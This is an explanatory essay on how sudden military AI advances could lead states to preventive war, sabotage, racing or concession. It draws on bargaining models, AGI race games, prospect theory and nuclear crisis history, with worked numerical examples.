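# Capability Shocks and Escalation in Military Competition over Artificial Intelligence

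## Capability shocks, escalation and concession: the basic terms

A capability shock is a sudden change, real or perceived, in a rival's military capability that comes faster than other states can adjust to it. The atomic bomb is the standard example. Strategists now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) could produce another, and whether governments would respond by attacking the rival, sabotaging its programme, racing to catch up, bargaining, or giving way. No known war has begun over an AI advance, so researchers draw on formal models, older technologies, war games and strategic argument, and they take much of their vocabulary from the nuclear age.

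### What makes a change a shock

Shocks differ in size, speed, visibility and expected duration, and size gets most of the attention. Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a US nonprofit research institute, described an extreme case to a Senate subcommittee, in which a company announces a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might bring a "decisive wonder weapon". Definitions of AGI vary, but here it means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. His example of such a weapon, which The Washington Times (2025) quoted from the written testimony, was a first cyber strike so complete that the victim could not launch one in return.

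Whether an improvement comes fast enough to be a shock depends on how quickly the other side can adjust. One that takes five years to arrive is no shock to a state that can match it in three. Technologies also differ in how visible they are. After August 1945 nobody doubted that the atomic bomb worked, whereas software gives outsiders little to observe. Faster, Please!'s *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* recounts a fictional crisis that RAND staged in 2025. In it, American officials lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks as a new Chinese AI system comes online, and they still cannot tell how capable the system is.

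How long a lead is expected to last may matter as much as its size. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, called the first-mover advantage in AI and cyber operations "significant but perishable" in a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. A perishable lead gives the leader a reason to use it soon and the rival a reason to hold out until it fades. If both sides expect the lead to last, the leader can wait, but the rival may conclude that its position will only get worse and feel pressure to act soon.

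### Laboratory results, fielded capabilities, advantages and beliefs

News of an AI breakthrough can refer to a laboratory result, a fielded military capability, a battlefield advantage or a rival's belief about any of these. A laboratory result is performance in a test, such as a model finding flaws in software. A military capability is fielded once units have the tool, know how to use it and have plans that depend on it. A battlefield advantage is a better outcome against an opponent who is working to prevent it. A rival's belief about any of the three may be wrong.

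Turning a research result into a military capability is mostly an organisational task. Owen Daniels's *The "AI RMA"* divides a revolution in military affairs into technological change, the evolution of military systems, new ways of operating, and the adaptation of organisations. A laboratory can supply only the first of these.

A fielded capability can also fail to bring an advantage. The German Me 262 of 1945, the first operational jet fighter, was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND study (Burdette et al., 2026), uses the two aircraft to show how larger numbers can offset better quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains the reasoning, which rests on the Lanchester square law, a model of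 attrition from the First World War. The law assumes that every unit can fire on any enemy unit, so each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting. On that assumption, a force's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number, and a threefold advantage in numbers cancels a ninefold advantage in lethality (3² = 9).

The study's modern example pits 300 advanced autonomous fighters against 950 cheaper drones, with each fighter nine times as effective as a drone. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win, with about 300 left when all the fighters are destroyed. With 900 drones, the two sides would have wiped each other out. A real battle would be less certain because the equations leave out luck, surprise and geography, but it is hard to avoid the lesson that strength rises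 with the square of numbers and only in proportion to quality. RAND's analysts think a ninefold edge in quality is probably about the largest any side will get against a sophisticated opponent.

A state can believe that a rival has a capability that the rival lacks. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American government argued that Iraq had active weapons programmes, but the occupying forces did not find them. AI leaves wide room for such errors. Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, points out that there may be no clear threshold at which a state "has" a very advanced AI, and that having one would not guarantee that its armed forces could use it. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, adds that both the models and the data behind them are opaque, even to the engineers. Perry World House's *The Artificial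 General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) lists "perception versus reality" among the dilemmas of the AGI race. A state can also be unaware of a rival's real capability, in which case fear of that capability cannot affect what it does.

### How AI could change military power

AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. Lonergan, following the political scientist Michael Horowitz, compares it to electricity, which makes other things work better. The military uses that matter most here are cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, autonomous weapons, and faster planning. Burdette and colleagues examine them through four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

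Autonomous weapons affect the first. In 2024, the defence analyst Paul Scharre described most drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine as still remotely piloted and useless without a communications link (*Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*). Autonomy removes the need for that link, as well as for a pilot's training, seat and life support. ScienceBlog reports an estimate that a robotic fighter resembling the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie costs 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20. Under the square law, the 4.7 robotic aircraft that could be bought for the price of one J-20 would offset a quality gap of about 22 to 1. Mass production could therefore cause a shock as easily as a technical breakthrough, and a state watching only for breakthroughs might miss it.

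In intelligence and targeting, AI can combine satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals faster than analysts can. The study predicts that the hiding side will keep up by using AI for deception, with swarms of decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed to gaps in satellite coverage. It also argues that combining sensor data is NP-hard, which means that no known method guarantees a quick answer as the problem grows. This is weaker protection than it sounds, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a commander hunting for missile launchers may need only a good guess. The better argument is that no computer can analyse information it does not have.

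The same limit applies to planning. AI can speed up staff work and recommend courses of action, but forward units and headquarters each know things the other does not. The paper therefore predicts that mission command, in which senior leaders set the aims and local units choose the means, will survive.

Experts are least settled on cyber operations. Defenders must guard everything against an attacker who needs only one flaw, but Burdette and colleagues think AI could favour the defence in the long term, chiefly by producing software with fewer flaws. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic effect, above all because experts were scarce, and that AI relieves this constraint. Analysts at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, see no single answer because attackers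 and defenders have too many different goals. The two RAND views, Burdette's and Sulmeyer's, can both be right at different times. If attackers gain first and defenders later, the dangerous period is the interval between, and nobody knows how long it would last.

Slow adoption and enemy countermeasures can keep any of these possibilities from producing a real shift in power. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army, warns against expecting soldiers and AI to combine smoothly, because good units rely on their members' close knowledge of each other. In August 2026 RAND researchers were still urging the US Air Force to treat AI training as a readiness issue for its officers generally and to start with small trials of certificate courses, according to Military Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026).

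Opponents can also attack the AI itself. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* names data, algorithms and computing power as the targets, and cyber, physical and electromagnetic attack as the means. Such countermeasures reduce an advantage, but they also carry a risk to strategic stability. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to what happens to that stability when someone disrupts or manipulates a system that a military relies on.

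### The possible responses

A state that faces a shock can respond in ten broad ways, and most governments would combine several. It can ignore the change, judging that the rival's result will not work in real operations. It can imitate what the rival has done, or race, which means spending to get ahead rather than just catch up. It can harden itself by repairing networks, dispersing forces and building spare capacity, so that the rival's new tool achieves less. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) bases its strategy on hardening, as an alternative to an all-out race. The state can also seek allies or restrict technology, for instance by denying the rival advanced chips.

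A state can try to take away a rival's capability through sabotage, which damages the rival's programme by covert or deniable means, or through attack, which uses open force. The two can be hard to separate, and RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) treats both cyberattacks and military force as preventive actions that could lead to armed conflict. The state can also negotiate. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war.

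Last, it can concede, which means giving up something of value in the dispute, such as territory, a policy or a claim. A government that flies fewer sorties but keeps all its demands has reduced its use of force without conceding.

### Escalation, threats and promises

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant, so an act can be escalation even if the side that committed it thought it trivial. This definition follows *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND. *Dangerous Thresholds* describes deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. In deliberate escalation, a combatant seeks an advantage, tries to avoid defeat or sends a signal. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose but doesn't realise that the enemy will see a threshold crossed. Accidental escalation results from mistakes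 such as bombing the wrong target.

AI leaves considerable scope for inadvertent escalation because rivals have little experience interpreting attacks on data centres or the corruption of training data. The Atlantic Council's study suggests that escalation would still depend on the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties, rather than on whether a system contains AI.

Deterrence uses threats to prevent an act, such as an attack on satellites, while compellence uses them to force one, such as shutting down a computing centre. Deterrence can rest on the threat of punishment or on denial, which means persuading the enemy that the act will fail. Morgan and colleagues consider punishment less reliable when the enemy has more at stake than the side making the threat, because that enemy will bear more pain and doubt the other side's resolve.

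A threat also needs assurance, a credible promise that a state will not be harmed or pressed further if it complies. Following Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped much of Cold War strategy, Lonergan argues that a state has no reason to comply if it will be punished anyway. She argues that autonomous systems could make a threat more believable but weaken the assurance, because the adversary may doubt that anyone can call the systems off.

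Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. It limits what any capability shock can achieve, because a state that keeps it can still make conquest ruinous. Morgan and colleagues observe that new nuclear powers usually lack it at first and so feel pressure to use their weapons before they lose them. An AI that could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers might put older nuclear powers in the same position. According to Lonergan's summary, Edward Geist, a co-author of the four-competitions study, argues instead that AI will help states hide their forces and that nuclear deterrence can hold.

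A preemptive attack answers an enemy attack that the attacker believes to be imminent. A preventive attack aims to stop a future shift in power when no enemy attack is imminent. Governments prefer to call their attacks preemptive. Israeli officials used the word for their strikes on Iran in June 2025, although the aim was to stop Iran from developing a nuclear weapon, which makes the strikes preventive in the sense used here. Capability shocks mostly raise the question of preventive attack, since the rival fears how the new power might be used later. A cyber tool able to disable a country's defences within hours would blur the distinction, because its owner could attack with few visible preparations.

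### The same shock, opposite reactions

States may respond to the same capability shock in different ways. If one country gains a large lead in cyber operations, the weaker side may attack before the lead grows, particularly if it sees a commitment problem, in which the stronger side cannot credibly promise to keep a deal later. The weaker side may instead decide that resistance is hopeless and yield. The stronger side may press its demands because winning has become easier, or relax because it no longer feels threatened.

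Leaders may escalate because of foreclosed options, the belief that every alternative is gone, is closing or leads to an unacceptable loss. They may also escalate because of overwhelming strength, the belief that their side can win with acceptable losses whatever the rival does. The military facts alone don't determine either belief. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a 2025 exercise about a Chinese crash programme to build AGI. Participants received the same scenario, but those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, while those who worried most about the safety of the technology were willing to give up some American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

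Superiority does not reliably produce submission either. In the cases that Morgan and colleagues studied, when one side tried to dominate a committed opponent at every level of violence, the weaker side more often escalated in return, looking for some other way to hurt the stronger. OODA Loop's *What Does the Nuclear Age Teach Us About Managing Escalation* similarly says that leaders who feel they are losing control of a confrontation might not capitulate. Much depends on what the weaker side expects to happen after it complies. A government can give way over a data centre if it expects to keep its territory and independence, but it has little reason to if it expects the next demand to be for its own removal.

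## Bargaining models of a sudden shift in power

Political scientists study this fear of further demands with bargaining models, which treat a dispute as a negotiation over something valuable, with war as the alternative. The models represent each state as a single rational decision-maker, so they leave out panic, wishful thinking and domestic politics. They can still explain how a shift in power starts a war that both sides would have made concessions to avoid.

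### Why war is a puzzle

Wars are costly, so two states that could foresee how a war would end should do better by agreeing on that result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two players dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

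Suppose two states, A and B, are competing for a prize. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cause losses of a for A and b for B, measured as fractions of the prize's value. Both prefer a peaceful division of the prize to war if A's share is between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It always exists if war causes losses, the prize is divisible and leaders don't enjoy all-or-nothing gambles.

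Some familiar explanations of war do not explain why the two sides fail to reach a deal. A leader may expect a war's gains to exceed its losses, but a deal could deliver the same gains with smaller losses. A rival's growth is not a sufficient explanation either, because the rival has strong reason to offer concessions while it is still weak. Some prizes, such as a throne, look indivisible, but states can usually compensate the side that gives one up with money or concessions on other issues. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even when a prize is indivisible, there are agreements that both sides prefer to fighting, and that the real obstacle is their inability to commit to keeping them.

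### Private information and commitment problems

If each of the two players is certain of winning, fighting now looks worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Fearon argues that two rational states with the same facts would estimate the same odds, so they can disagree this widely only if they have private information about their forces, plans or resolve. Each could tell the other what it knows, but each gets a better deal by seeming stronger than it is, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

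Proving a capability can also weaken it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, many Russians underrated Japan's forces, but explaining its war plans to correct them could have helped Russia counter those plans. A state with a new cyber weapon has the same problem, since a demonstration may show the rival which flaws to fix.

Analysts with identical information may also reach different conclusions about an unfamiliar technology because the problem is too complex for them. Fearon classes this as bounded rationality and accepts that it may matter more in practice than secret capabilities. He knew of no clear case in which leaders took a rival's firmness in a crisis as evidence of greater military strength, although fully rational leaders should often do so. Because AI systems are so opaque, honest disagreement about them seems at least as likely as concealment.

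A commitment problem can cause war even when neither state is hiding anything. A state that will be much stronger next year would happily promise today not to exploit its strength, since the promise might save it from an attack. But nothing will make it keep its word next year, and the declining state knows this. In Fearon's account, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the rival has grown. The prospect of a long run of worse bargains is reason enough for it to fight while the odds are good, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up this reasoning as "better now than later".

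One of Fearon's examples is Germany in 1914. German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia might have gained by promising restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not produce the war by itself, because Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

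Powell shows that no deal can prevent an attack when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the value the two sides save by not fighting. The rising state can hand over everything in dispute today and promise a share of the future. Its promise is credible only up to a point, because it will never accept less later than it could win by fighting. If today's concession and the credible part of the promise add up to less than the declining state expects from war now, the declining state does better by attacking.

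For patient states, the condition for war in Powell's model reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause war. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because Δ cannot exceed 1. War between nuclear powers with secure second-strike forces should be this destructive, unless the shock also threatens those forces and so makes war less destructive for the attacker.

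### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a prize is worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war today with probability p₁, at a cost of c, and the winner would keep the prize in both periods. War is therefore worth 2p₁ − c to the declining state. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize today, and tomorrow it gets a share equal to p₂, its chance of winning after the shift. It attacks if 2p₁ − c is greater than 1 + p₂.

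Let p₁ be 0.7 and c be 0.1, so war is worth 1.3. If the shock would cut the state's chance of winning to 0.2, waiting is worth 1.2 and the state attacks, even though the rising state offers everything it has today. If the chance would fall only to 0.4, waiting is worth 1.4 and the state does not attack.

Setting tomorrow's share at p₂ is a compromise between the published models. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the offers and keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting, while in Powell's the declining state does both. Choosing among these assumptions changes the threshold but not the logic.

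Now suppose the state is unsure whether the shock is real. With probability q its chance of winning will fall to 0.2, and otherwise it will stay at 0.7. Waiting is then worth 1.7 − 0.5q, and attacking is better only if q exceeds 0.8. A state that attacks when q is 0.9 still has one chance in ten of fighting over a false alarm.

The state can also choose sabotage. Suppose sabotage costs k and, if the shock is real, has a 40% chance of restoring the odds to 0.7. Sabotage is then worth 1.7 − 0.3q − k.

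| Chance that the shock is real (q) | Wait | Attack | Sabotage at k = 0.1 | Sabotage at k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | **1.50** | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.38 |
| 0.6 | 1.40 | 1.30 | **1.42** | 1.32 |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 1.30 | **1.33** | 1.23 |

At a cost of 0.1, sabotage beats waiting once q exceeds 0.5, and it beats war for every q below 1. At a cost of 0.2, it never beats waiting, so the state chooses between waiting and war. When q is 0.9, this increase in cost changes the best choice from sabotage to war. A country that protects its laboratories well against covert interference might therefore push a frightened rival towards open force. However, the example assumes that sabotage provokes no retaliation and that the rising state still gives up the prize today. If either assumption fails, the true cost of sabotage is higher than the one used here.

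Theorists call low-level conflict of this kind "hassling", and they disagree about its effects. *Hassling as Money Burning* presents it as a way to prevent a larger war. If the minor clashes might continue after a larger war, the winner would gain less from it, which makes that war less tempting. Schram, in *When Deterrence Fails*, finds that a greater ability to hassle can make outcomes worse when that ability is private information, because the rising state does not know how fast it can grow without provoking a response.

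Leaders may attack because their options are closing or because they feel strong. In this example, the state needs both reasons. Even if the shock would leave it with no chance of winning tomorrow, it attacks only if p₁ is above 0.55. A weaker state takes the prize today and accepts its decline. This result depends on the short horizon. With many periods ahead, one period's concession counts for less, so a weaker state may also attack.

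A smaller fall in power is enough to make a state attack if it starts out dominant. The state in the example tolerates a fall of up to 40 percentage points when p₁ is 0.7, but only 20 when p₁ is 0.9. A dominant state can already win most of the prize by force, so the rising state has little extra to offer. Schub's *Unfair Fights* derives the same relationship from extended bargaining models and reports statistical support for it. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) reaches a compatible judgement about AGI, that preventive war is unlikely but is more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one.

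Human players respond to the incentives much as the models predict. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, ran a two-stage laboratory game and found fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising side could commit itself, when players could communicate, and when play was repeated. High fighting costs almost eliminated preventive wars if the rising side's first offer was large enough. The stakes in a laboratory are far lower than national survival, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

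### Hidden programmes and false alarms

The shock in the example comes from outside, but most large shifts in military power result from a decision to invest. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that this changes the outcome because a threat can deter the investment. If the investment is visible, the rival can threaten to attack before it increases the state's power. The state then has no reason to invest, and neither the shift nor the war occurs.

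A hidden programme removes this protection. The state may hope to finish its new capability before its rival can respond, and a rival that knows this may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the Iraq War of 2003. In a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake wrote that the model's key innovation is the delay between an investment and its military effect, which gives the other side time to attack. Even with little to hide, Iraq had some reason to keep inspectors out, because their records of its forces could have helped an enemy. A government asked to open its data centres to inspection might have the same worry.

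The q in the worked example now depends on what both sides do. A secret programme becomes more tempting as detection gets harder, and a rival that understands this will raise its estimate of q even if it has found no evidence of one.

Uncertainty can also favour peace. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift and has them estimate the shift from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer of them, and the paper reports supporting evidence from data on interstate wars. Similarly, in the worked example, a state that would attack if the threat were certain waits whenever q is below 0.8. Doubt about the size of a shift makes states more patient, which is compatible with the finding that they become more suspicious when a programme can be hidden.

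The models don't support the conclusion that better intelligence always helps. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe (2016) modelled a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme and waits to attack until success seems imminent. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the state finds out, so both surprise breakthroughs and mistaken wars can occur. A Rising Powers Initiative summary adds that policies to improve monitoring or delay programmes may encourage proliferation.

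Powell similarly argues that Britain began the crises of the 1930s unsure of Hitler's aims and grew more willing to fight as it learned what they were. Clearing up a misunderstanding prevents war only if a deal exists that both sides would accept and keep.

### Gradual shifts, first strikes and bargaining over the source of power

A slower shift gives the rising state more time to compensate the declining one. If the worked example has a third period and the declining state's odds fall from 0.7 to 0.2 immediately after the first, war today is worth 2.1 − c and waiting is worth 1.4 (the whole prize once, then 0.2 twice). The declining state attacks unless war costs at least 0.7. If the odds fall by the same total in two equal steps, to 0.45 and then to 0.2, the rising state must still offer 0.9 over the last two periods to match the declining state's odds at that point. Waiting is now worth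 1.9, and a war cost of 0.2 is enough to keep the peace.

Early warning helps less if the decline is no slower. If the odds stay at 0.7 for two periods and then drop to 0.2, the state in the example collects the prize in the first period and attacks in the second. Bas and Coe describe this kind of watching and waiting.

A first-strike advantage can cause a similar problem. Powell points out that a state that chooses to bargain gives its rival the chance to strike, which amounts to a sudden shift in power in the rival's favour. In his model, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, bargaining breaks down once striking first rather than second raises a patient state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause wars on their own, since the European powers had the same weapons before July 1914 and were at peace. He thinks these advantages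 mostly make other disputes harder to settle. He adds that a technology that makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, without favouring the side that moves first, may discourage war, because states that want above all to survive will dislike the risk.

Bargaining is harder when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power, because conceding it can also strengthen the other side in later disputes. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

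Such disputes still need not end in war. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's in which the stronger side takes the prize in slices. If each slice changes the military balance only slightly, the weaker side never gains by fighting and gradually gives up the prize. Peace breaks down if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the balance abruptly. Powell adds that if war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, the change has to be fairly large to guarantee fighting. Computing power is easy to trade in small amounts, so it should be easier to bargain over than a single breakthrough that might decide the whole competition.

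### Whether the rising state should hide, reveal or share its gain

Hiding a gain protects the rising state from attack until the new capability is ready, and it preserves surprise. However, rivals then keep offering terms that suited the old balance of power. Fearon notes that a rising state may even seek a fight to show that it is stronger than others realise. But if a state expects a preventive attack, revealing an unfinished capability could be its worst choice, because this raises the rival's estimate of q without giving the rising state any means of defence.

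Sharing the gain deals with the commitment problem more directly. If the source of new strength is transferable, the rising state can give some of it away to reduce the shift its rival fears. In earlier centuries, European states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains, which Fearon interprets as a way to limit such shifts. An AI equivalent might be shared access to a model or computing power. That would work only if the recipient could use what it received and the giver could not later withdraw it.

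A rising state can also try to show that it has no hostile aims, but its promises are weak evidence because a hostile state could make the same promises to avoid containment while it grows. *Hedging for Better Bets* suggests that the declining state can help by adopting limited containment from the start. The rising state then gains less by faking cooperation, so cooperative behaviour becomes better evidence of good intentions. In this model, preventive war occurs only when the declining state knows that the two sides' goals conflict. Fearon's model is more pessimistic because it assumes such a conflict throughout, and even a rising state with modest aims will use a stronger bargaining position.

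### Power transition theory

Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski introduced in 1958, is an older account of rising and declining states. In Organski's view, a dominant state runs the international order to suit itself and its friends. War is most likely when a challenger that dislikes this order becomes as powerful as the dominant state, and the challenger usually starts it.

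Bargaining theorists expect the declining state to attack while it is still ahead. In their models, the danger depends on how far and how fast the balance is about to move, not on whether the two states are near equality. The two approaches therefore lead to different predictions about a shock that would extend a dominant state's lead. According to power transition theory, a bigger lead should be stabilising because a challenge becomes hopeless. Fearon's and Powell's reasoning implies a danger of war just before the lead grows, when the challenger can still fight.

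Organski was thinking of industrialisation and population growth, which take decades, so his theory is of little use for analysing a capability that arrives within months. It is more useful for its claim that a state's behaviour depends on whether it is satisfied with the existing order. A state that finds the order tolerable may let a rival pull ahead, even where a model based only on power would predict an attack.

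### Game models of the AGI race

The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two mechanisms to a race for superintelligence and treats commitment problems as the more dangerous. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) instead ask whether two countries will accelerate their AGI programmes at the expense of safety. Neither country in their model can attack the other or offer it a concession.

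Each country chooses baseline or accelerated development, and exactly one of them builds AGI. The winner receives A and the other country receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm that represents misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers. War is therefore one of the risks of haste in this model, whereas governments choose it in Fearon's and Powell's models.

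A country that accelerates while its rival holds back makes an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds the shared cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2 and x is 0.3. The gain is then 0.2 × 8, or 1.6, so any shared cost below 1.6 leads to a race. A higher cost produces a coordination game, in which mutual restraint is stable as long as each country expects the other to hold back. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate, because it will bear the shared cost either way. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize verification.

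They also examine a repeated version, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn smaller returns until it does. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and the baseline strategy earns better returns in the meantime. In both versions, the two countries have the same information and see the same risks and benefits, so neither version includes the secrets and misjudgements central to Debs and Monteiro's account.

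*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, adds hostile action to a series of games between the United States and China. In the first game, mutual cooperation produces the most growth, but both sides choose sabotage. "Wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes each make the rivalry less stable when added. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repeated play can support cooperation if the countries are patient enough and the benefits of restraint in the meantime are large enough. Root finds that cooperation becomes possible once the model includes accumulating dangers to both sides, such as misuse and proliferation. A shared danger gives both governments a reason to want a deal, but each must still trust the other not to exploit any lead it gains while the deal is in force.

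## Foreclosed options and overwhelming strength as rival explanations

A leader deciding whether to escalate compares the likely outcome with that of the best alternative. Suppose a leader values escalation at 30 and a settlement at 50, and so prefers to settle. In the foreclosed-options explanation, the value of settling falls to 20, and the leader escalates because the alternatives have become so bad. In the overwhelming-strength explanation, the prospects of fighting improve until escalation is worth 60, and the leader escalates because victory looks so likely. Either change can produce the same attack, so a historian cannot tell from the attack alone which belief lay behind it.

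Bargaining models derive both values from military power and the costs of war, but leaders have to estimate them, often under stress and with their own careers at stake.

### Foreclosed options

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published *Prospect Theory*, an account of how people choose between risky options. They asked people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble had a larger expected loss, 3,200 pounds, but 92% chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80% preferred the certain 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they already have, and that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains.

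A leader who treats last year's balance of power as normal will see a settlement that reflects a rival's AI breakthrough as a certain loss. The leader may choose war even at poor odds because it offers some chance of regaining the old position. In bargaining models, by contrast, a declining state attacks only if war is worth more than waiting. The rival's leaders may be just as unwilling to compromise, because once they think of the new capability as theirs, giving it up is also a loss. Both governments may then gamble to avoid losing the same thing.

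Prospect theory does not specify which reference point a leader will adopt, so an analyst who already knows that a war occurred can always find one that fits. It is also uncertain how far the theory applies to experienced politicians. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, cite research that found elites were less likely than the general public to take risks when facing losses.

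Leaders can also gamble without any psychological bias. Suppose a country would lose 10 by ending a war now, while fighting on brings a 20% chance of losing nothing and an 80% chance of losing 30. The country should settle, because it would lose 24 on average by fighting on. But a leader who would be removed after any defeat has no chance of keeping power by settling and a 20% chance by fighting on. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. The incentive depends on the leader being punished about as severely for a small defeat as for a large one. A leader who could retire safely after a small defeat but would be executed after a large one has good reason to settle.

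In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans used this reasoning to explain why German leaders in the First World War kept fighting for ambitious aims as their prospects worsened. Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare early in 1917, which helped bring the United States into the war. Cebul and colleagues mention a different account of that decision by the political scientist Scott Wolford, who argues that German leaders had come to believe the Americans would intervene anyway to protect the money they had lent to Germany's enemies. Restraint would then have gained Germany nothing. Both accounts describe foreclosed options, but they suggest different remedies. A leader who fears removal might accept an offer of personal safety, whereas one who thinks war is inevitable needs evidence that the other side will stay out.

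A third source of foreclosed options is the fear that one concession will invite the next, though scholars disagree about why this fear leads to resistance. Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that a weak state may refuse a demand to build a reputation for toughness and so discourage later demands. Cebul and colleagues think the reason is often simpler, in that the target expects intolerable demands whatever it does and may as well keep what it has for as long as it can. Resistance makes sense on Sechser's account only when the state expects to survive and benefit from its reputation, whereas Cebul and colleagues' account allows for resistance by a state that expects no future at all. A state with several enemies also has a reason to concede, because fighting one uses up forces it needs to deter the others.

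The fear is strongest when the demand endangers the target. *Coercion, Survival, and War*, a study of thirty crises between the United States and much weaker states since the Second World War, argues that the weak states that resisted did so because the demands threatened their survival. On this account, Washington failed because it asked for too much, and a more frightening threat would not have helped. A demand that a rival shut down its most advanced AI programme could provoke the same resistance if the rival thinks the programme is essential to its defence.

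### Emotion and choice in nuclear crises

The belief that no options remain can also come from anger, fear or humiliation. Pauly and McDermott examine this possibility in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), beginning with a puzzle about nuclear threats. If both sides can retaliate, starting a nuclear war is suicidal, so neither can credibly threaten to start one deliberately.

Thomas Schelling's solution to the problem of making nuclear threats credible was the "threat that leaves something to chance". He compared two nuclear powers to mountaineers tied together at the edge of a cliff. Although neither can credibly threaten to jump, either can raise the risk that both will slip by stepping closer to the edge. The climber who cares less about the dispute should give way first. Schelling's theory seems to require that leaders lose control, since a rational leader who still had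 a choice would always stop short of disaster. Powell concluded more strictly that nothing is left to chance if both sides are rational and in control.

Pauly and McDermott reply that chance and choice can coexist. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace at about the same time. Neither incident started a war by itself. Kennedy still had to decide whether to retaliate for the lost aircraft, and he chose not to. Another president might have chosen differently, and Pauly and McDermott argue that this uncertainty about how a particular person will react is what makes nuclear threats frightening.

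They describe three sources of risk: accidents, a leader's self-control, and the leader's limited control over other people. In each case the danger comes partly from how leaders interpret and respond to events, so escalation need not proceed in regular steps. A leader may show little reaction to several provocations and then respond violently to one more.

The theory applies to crises between states with secure second-strike forces. It is about individual decisions, so it does not model how two leaders' choices affect each other. It is relevant to foreclosed options because "no choice" describes a leader's judgement, and someone still has to give the order unless the state has built a machine that retaliates automatically.

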